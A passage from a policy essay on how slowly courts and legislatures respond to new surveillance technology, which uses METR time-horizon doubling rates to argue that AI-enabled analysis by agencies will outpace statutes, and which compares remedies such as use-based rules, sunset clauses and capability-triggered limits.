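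Regan's account fits the slow response to *Smith* well. It fits the Email Privacy Act less easily, because that bill had large companies behind it and no opposition in the House. Still, weak interest among voters may explain why a few senators could block such a popular bill without voters punishing them at the next election.

In a later essay on the book, Regan argues that the politics would change if people saw privacy as valuable to society as well as to individuals. The debate over the telephone database offers some support for this, since the programme affected nearly everyone and its critics often spoke of a free society. But the Senate dropped its opposition only when section 215 expired.

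### Do legislatures adapt faster than courts?

In *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004), the law professor Orin Kerr argued that legislatures should write the main rules while a technology is changing, and that judges should be cautious until it settles. He thought legislators could consult experts, write detailed rules in advance and revise them often. Judges have to wait for a case, decide it on the facts of an old investigation and then follow the precedent it sets. He estimated that Fourth Amendment rules trail both statutes and technology by at least a decade.

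One of Kerr's examples was the pen register, which police were using widely by the 1960s, although the Supreme Court did not rule on it until 1979. Solove replied that Congress did not legislate on it until 1986. He counted only five years in which Congress had made major changes to electronic surveillance law: 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001. Leaving out 1978, the gaps for domestic investigations were 34, 18 and 15 years.

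Those gaps between statutes are weaker evidence of delay than they look, because a statute that still fits the technology does not need replacing. Solove's stronger point is that Congress made only small changes to the 1986 act during the last gap, even as e-mail and the web became everyday tools.

A fairer test is to ask who first restricted each practice:

| Practice | Congress | Federal courts, under the Constitution |
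|---|---|---|
| Telephone taps | 1934, in part | 1967 |
| Government access to bank records | 1978 | No |
| Recording dialled numbers | 1986 | No |
| Obtaining stored e-mail | 1986 | 2010 |
| Thermal imaging of homes | No | 2001 |
| GPS trackers on cars | No | 2012 |
| Searching an arrested person's phone | No | 2014 |

Congress acted first in four of the seven cases, all by 1986, and courts acted first in the other three, all since 2001. Kerr's view was reasonable when he published it, because Congress had acted first in most of the examples then available. The later cases support Solove's argument that judges must rule whenever a defendant raises an issue, while legislators can leave it alone indefinitely. The two columns are not independent, however, because a court ruling that protects people also reduces the pressure for a statute, as *Warshak* probably did.

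Kerr also expected statutes to be clearer and better balanced. Solove replied that Congress's rules were so complicated that Kerr had built much of his career on explaining them. The statutes also leave odd gaps. The wiretap law does not cover silent video, and federal medical privacy rules protect a diagnosis held by a hospital but not the same diagnosis typed into a health website. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove criticizes the 1986 act for being tied closely to the technology of its day, which encourages police to choose tools covered by its weaker provisions.

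Solove preferred the sequence of *Berger* and Title III, in which the Court set out principles and Congress worked out the procedure. He did not conclude that courts are the better institution. Under his approach, judges would ask whether a statute keeps searches narrow, directs them at particular suspects and provides real oversight. A law on thermal imagers could then replace the ordinary warrant with a different kind of court order if it had other safeguards.

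Kerr later argued in *The Effect of Legislation on Fourth Amendment Protection* that judges should interpret the Constitution without regard to what the legislature has done. A weak statute would then neither lower the constitutional minimum nor excuse a court from setting one. But he would leave some practices entirely to Congress. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a critical review of his recent book, objects that he would not apply the Fourth Amendment when the government buys private data online. Relying on Congress has so far left those purchases without any federal restriction.

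### How quickly governments have made rules for AI

The 2026 scheme that dates AI rules by announcement, recognition and binding rule has produced the most direct measurements for AI. It follows six milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving cars and the protein-prediction program AlphaFold 2, up to the end of 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Median from announcement to binding rule | After merging related milestones |
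|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months | 31 months |
| European Union | 32.1 months | At least 62 months |
| United States | Not reached | Not reached |
| Britain | Not reached | Not reached |

"Not reached" means that fewer than half of the milestones had a binding rule by the cut-off, though some may have had one. The United States, for example, had a binding rule for self-driving cars after 24 months.

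China looks much faster than the others, but this depends heavily on how milestones are counted. Its lag is 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5 months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three and a half months later. Both lags end in August 2023, when a single set of rules on generative AI took effect. Counting those rules twice adds two fast responses to a sample of six. Merging the two milestones corrects for this and triples China's median lag, but it leaves even fewer cases.

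China's rules also came from government agencies rather than a legislature. A closer British comparison would be the data retention regulations of 2018, which ministers completed six months after a court ruling. Italy used existing data protection law to block ChatGPT temporarily about 120 days after its release. President Biden issued his executive order on AI 334 days after the release, but his successor revoked it. Officials can usually act faster than legislators when they already have the legal power, and they can often reverse those actions just as easily.

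The EU figures show how much depends on the date at which the count stops. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts 610 days from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force, while another count gives 373 days to the act's completion. Both are correct, but the shorter one stops when negotiators reached a political agreement:

| End of the count | Days after ChatGPT's release | Months |
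|---|---|---|
| Negotiators agree, 8 December 2023 | 373 | 12.3 |
| The Parliament and the Council sign, 13 June 2024 | 561 | 18.4 |
| The act enters into force, 1 August 2024 | 610 | 20.0 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin, 2 August 2025 | 976 | 32.1 |

The trigger lags for surveillance laws end at enactment, so the comparable figure for the AI Act is the 18.4 months from ChatGPT's release to the act's enactment. That is slightly shorter than the 22-month median for surveillance laws, but the Commission had proposed the act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to a bill already well advanced.

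Even uncontroversial bills can take more than a year to become law in the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists delays of 435, 445 and 664 days for three American laws that touch on AI, apparently counted from introduction to signature. The 445-day law set up AI training for government purchasing staff, which hardly anyone had reason to oppose. A trigger lag of 22 months may therefore be due in good part to ordinary legislative procedure, as well as to any reluctance to regulate surveillance.

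These figures differ from the total lags for surveillance laws mainly because the two are counted from different starting points. The EU's AI Act took 18 months counted from the release of ChatGPT, but about 26 years counted from 1998, when the London borough of Newham, then in the EU, connected face recognition to its street cameras.

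## What the delays imply for governing AI-enabled analysis

Telephone tapping changed little in the six months between the Supreme Court's decision in *Katz* and Congress's passage of Title III in June 1968, so the delay did not make the statute out of date. AI models change much faster. An agency might replace its analysis software several times in 28 months, the median trigger lag when unanswered rulings are included.

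### Counting a delay in doublings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes such people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model that succeeds at about half of the jobs that take a skilled programmer two hours has a two-hour horizon.

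The longest task horizon for an AI model was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

If horizons double every d months, then over a delay of t months they grow by a factor of:

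2^(t / d)

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double almost eight times during a 28-month delay, becoming about 220 times as long. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill on the most advanced AI models that two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November 2026, would start only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. In 18 months, horizons would double five times, becoming 32 times as long.

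Slower doubling times give smaller numbers. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days for 2025 and about 210 days for the longer record. The table shows how many times longer the horizon would be at the end of each delay:

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 135 days | Every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, 45 days | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
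| Yearly review by the intelligence court, 12 months | 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Start of most SAFE AI Act measures, 18 months | 32 | 17 | 6 |
| Median trigger lag, 28 months | 220 | 80 | 17 |

Models that start at 27-hour tasks and improve at the slowest rate would reach tasks of about 450 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work, by the time a typical statute passed. At the fastest rate, they would reach tasks of nearly 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

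Neither rate is certain to last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update to the data, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Progress had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months amounts to the tenfold yearly growth the essay described. Progress could also speed up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

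### Software tasks are a rough proxy

The doubling time seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But compounding magnifies even small changes, and a 10 percent change either way puts the 28-month figure anywhere from about 135 to 400.

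A factor of 220 is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people use the trend to argue that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, although the benchmark measures software engineering. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

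AI models also appear more capable on work with a clear right answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, and cautions that it may not extend to other work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of models' time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

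Some surveillance tasks are short. A person can read an e-mail in a minute, and GPT-4 could already guess Reddit users' ages and home towns in 2023. For these tasks, the price per message and the amount of data an agency holds matter more than the longest job a model can finish. The ability to finish longer jobs helps with investigations that have many steps, such as following a charity's money through bank records, e-mails and travel data.

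An agency can often find out whether a model named the right account holder, so developers can train models to identify people more accurately. Predictions of violence are much harder to check, so models will probably improve at identifying people sooner than at judging whether they are dangerous.

The doubling calculation shows that a statute written around the tools described at the first hearing will probably describe old ones by the final vote, though it doesn't follow that an agency would be 220 times as good at watching people after 28 months.

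### Five years without political control

Some informal notes on regulatory lag from 2013 draw a bleak conclusion from such delays. They distinguish regulatory delay, when a technology works but officials have not yet permitted it, from regulatory lag, when people already use a technology but officials have not yet restricted it. Most software needs no permission, so it is subject to lag.

In one example, telephone hacking, hobbyists learned in the 1960s to make free calls by playing tones into the line, but Congress didn't pass its main computer crime law until the mid-1980s. Another example was high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. It became possible in 1998 and grew quickly from 2005, but Congress still had not passed a law on it by 2013, three years after a sudden market crash had made it notorious.

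According to the notes, politics appears to respond to technology over electoral cycles. AI could therefore advance for five years or more without meaningful political control, particularly if it made no obvious mistakes. In that case, governments would be as unprepared for an advance spread over five years as for a sudden one.

The examples were hand-picked, but the surveillance record gives the inference some support. The condition about obvious mistakes fits AI-enabled analysis especially well. Robert Williams knew that Detroit police had arrested the wrong man, but a woman whose messages a model has summarised for an intelligence analyst will probably never find out, so she can't complain or bring a case.

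Legal scholars call the law's difficulty in keeping up with technology the pacing problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives a recent example, in which the EU "scrambled to modify" its AI Act for generative models in 2023. Legislating earlier is also difficult, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), for a reason now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are plain, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

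Congress has run into problems both by legislating early and by waiting. It regulated e-mail early, in 1986, but wrongly predicted how people would use it. It waited to regulate government purchases of location data, and agencies came to rely on them.

### Are agencies an exception to slow adoption?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the models improve. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in safety-critical fields the spread of AI lags decades behind its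 invention.

If that holds for surveillance, legislators have more time than the doublings suggest. Some of the history supports this. Tampa's police scanned crowds in 2001, but face recognition took more than a decade to become routine. Before September 11, the intelligence agencies failed to act on what they already knew, an organisational failure that better software might not have fixed.

But agencies that already hold the data look like a partial exception. They don't have to persuade customers or collect new data, and the people harmed by an error are mostly outside the agency and can't switch to a competitor. The law requires drug companies to run trials, but an agency analysing e-mail it has lawfully collected often faces no comparable requirement. Claude was used in a military operation about six months after Anthropic's Pentagon contract, and Baden-Württemberg's police signed a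 contract for Palantir's software before they could legally use it.

Acting on analysis is slower, because somebody still has to open an investigation, get a warrant or make an arrest, and courts examine some of those steps. The exception is therefore strongest where analysis alone does harm, as when an official learns who a journalist's sources are.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting bottlenecks for their own sake, and call for serious institutional reform. Removing a bottleneck in medicine can bring a treatment to patients sooner. But the shortage of analysts was a bottleneck that protected people from their government, and a legislature that wants to keep that protection will have to write it into law.

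### Rules on use instead of devices

A rule for AI-enabled analysis could depend on what officials find out rather than on the equipment they use. For example, a statute could bar police from compiling a record of someone's associations without specific facts linking that person to a serious crime. It would apply equally whether police used index cards, a linked database or a language model, and Congress would not have to amend it when the model improved.

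Germany's 2023 constitutional ruling on police data analysis ties the legal requirements to how intrusive the analysis is, and state parliaments were able to write statutes to fit it. Title III, the 1968 US wiretap law, covered only communications that could be heard, which left data transmissions without its protection until Congress amended it in 1986.

A law can become outdated even if its wording is general. The 1986 act did not name devices, but its 180-day rule was still based on the price of storage. Definitions also give agencies discretion. The NSA separated "processing" from "querying" in its procedures, and much of what a language model does could fall into the less regulated category.

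Breaches of a rule on use are also hard to detect. An improper database query leaves no trace except what the software records, whereas an illegal wiretap leaves a wire that someone may find. Enforcing the rule would need logs of both the queries and the results, and an outsider with the authority to read them.

### Expiry dates and yearly approval

A sunset clause works by pressing supporters of a surveillance power to negotiate, since they lose the power if Congress does nothing. That worked for Section 215 in 2015, but not at its earlier renewals or when Section 702 lapsed in 2026. A deadline puts little pressure on Congress if members don't know what they are renewing or if the surveillance can outlast the statute. To have its full effect, the clause would have to end collection on the same day as the legal authority.

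The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. According to Roll Call, a 2026 draft AI bill would end the authorities of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, three years after enactment. An expiry date on a regulator's powers, like the one on California's body-camera ban, helps whoever the rules restrain. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in those three years, so the centre's powers could end just as its work became more difficult.

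The intelligence court reviews Section 702 procedures every year, more often than any sunset clause brings an American surveillance law up for renewal, and its review does not depend on Congress finding time. These reviews brought the NSA's new processing rules and the CIA's data-mining tool before a judge, while Congress renewed the law without mentioning AI.

The judges are limited in what they can do with what they learn. They hear mainly from the government, publish redacted opinions and apply a statute that contains no standard for AI. At the current rate, AI models' time horizons also grow about tenfold between reviews. Congress could require an agency to return to the court whenever it changes a model in a way that lets analysts learn more from the same data. The agency would decide which changes qualified, so the court would need a way to check those decisions.

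### Delegated powers

A regulator with existing powers can act in weeks. After share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took 35 days to publish a rule that halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent. The rule was a pilot and covered only the largest companies.

Hashim and colleagues explain that all three main AI bills currently proposed would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The regulator could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI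 Safety Legislation*, 2026).

These powers are aimed at companies that develop models, not intelligence agencies that use them. A Commerce Department official is badly placed to regulate such an agency, because the official belongs to the same executive branch and would need clearance to see the agency's systems. Delegated powers can also expand surveillance. In 2005, communications regulators extended the 1994 wiretapping rules to broadband providers, which Congress had appeared to exempt.

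### Limits that start at a measured capability

Congress could instead pass a limit now that takes effect when models reach a specified level of ability, without waiting for a new triggering event or another vote. In 2022, Virginia tied permission rather than a limit to performance, allowing police to use face recognition only if the software scored well enough in federal tests.

Virginia could rely on tests that already existed. For general AI models, legislators have mostly used the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than ability. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July 2026 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on the developers that spent the most. Computing power is a poor guide to surveillance ability, since a model trained with far fewer operations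 can sort and summarise e-mail.

Testing the ability directly is difficult and expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, finds that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million.

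The test results may still be imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that one model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's current rate, horizons take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. If a statutory limit took effect at a horizon of 24 hours, the agency and its critics could cite the same test for opposite conclusions about whether the limit applied.

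A test designed for surveillance would work better. Lermen and colleagues measured how many anonymous accounts a system could match to real people while keeping 99 percent of its matches correct. A law could require extra safeguards based on a score like this. But an agency would have to submit its classified tools for testing, or the law would have to rely on results from public models, which may lag behind those tools.

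### Disclosure, contracts and technical advice

Requiring agencies to disclose new tools addresses delay caused by secrecy, which accounted for most of the wait before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. California requires most local agencies to get approval at a public meeting before acquiring a cell-site simulator. A similar rule for AI tools could require agencies to publish what data a tool searches, whether it can infer identities and how often it makes errors, without revealing any targets.

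Disclosure makes a law possible but doesn't guarantee one. Congress, for example, has yet to act on cell-site simulators. A duty to disclose also depends on honest reporting, and the New Orleans police did not report honestly to the city council.

Contract terms can bind an agency as soon as both sides sign. Suppliers have protected people before, as e-mail providers did after *Warshak* and Google did with geofence requests. But the e-mail providers had a court ruling to cite, and in both cases the police could not get the same data elsewhere. The Pentagon, by contrast, could turn from Anthropic to OpenAI within a day. A contract is a useful stopgap where the supplier is hard to replace, but several companies sell capable language models, and an agency can run a freely downloadable one without negotiating with anyone.

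Better technical advice would help Congress write rules that last. A successor to the Office of Technology Assessment could explain why a rule based on typed names would not cover a question put to a language model, and could track changes in cost like the one that made the 180-day rule obsolete. But advice does little to persuade an unwilling Senate, as the Email Privacy Act's failure there suggests.

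Rules on use seem the best foundation because they go out of date most slowly and the other remedies can support them. A yearly review or a disclosure duty is more useful when a judge or journalist can compare the agency's conduct with a clear standard.

### Fast laws and prepared drafts

Legislatures should not necessarily try to move faster. Surveillance laws that extended state power tended to pass faster than those that restricted it. Britain passed a surveillance act in four days in 2014, and the High Court found it unlawful a year later. A rushed AI law might authorise broad analysis of stored data with untested safeguards.

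A flawed law can also prevent a better one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed by July 2026, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes a draft that Anthropic had circulated to legislators. He thinks that Congress, while it is ready to act, might pass this weak bill and then lose interest in a stronger one.

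Waiting does not avoid these risks, because legislators in a crisis use whatever text is available. In 2001 they used the Justice Department's list of older proposals. People who oppose hasty laws therefore have good reason to draft careful ones early. Privacy advocates have begun to do so with the six proposals Brookings published in April 2026 and Wyden's reform bill.

A draft doesn't guarantee influence. The 2001 proposals suited what a frightened Congress wanted, and Congress might have ignored a proposal to restrict surveillance. Restrictive drafts may have a better chance after a scandal or when a power is about to expire. They also need regular revision, because at METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double eight times between early 2026 and mid-2028.

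Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. That same week, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

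The three main proposals now before Congress concentrate on dangerous models and the companies that build them. If the next scandal involves an agency using a model to search Americans' messages, members can turn to Wyden's bill on purchased data and warrants and Slotkin's on mass surveillance by the Defense Department. Neither bill deals in detail with an analyst who asks a model a question without naming anyone.
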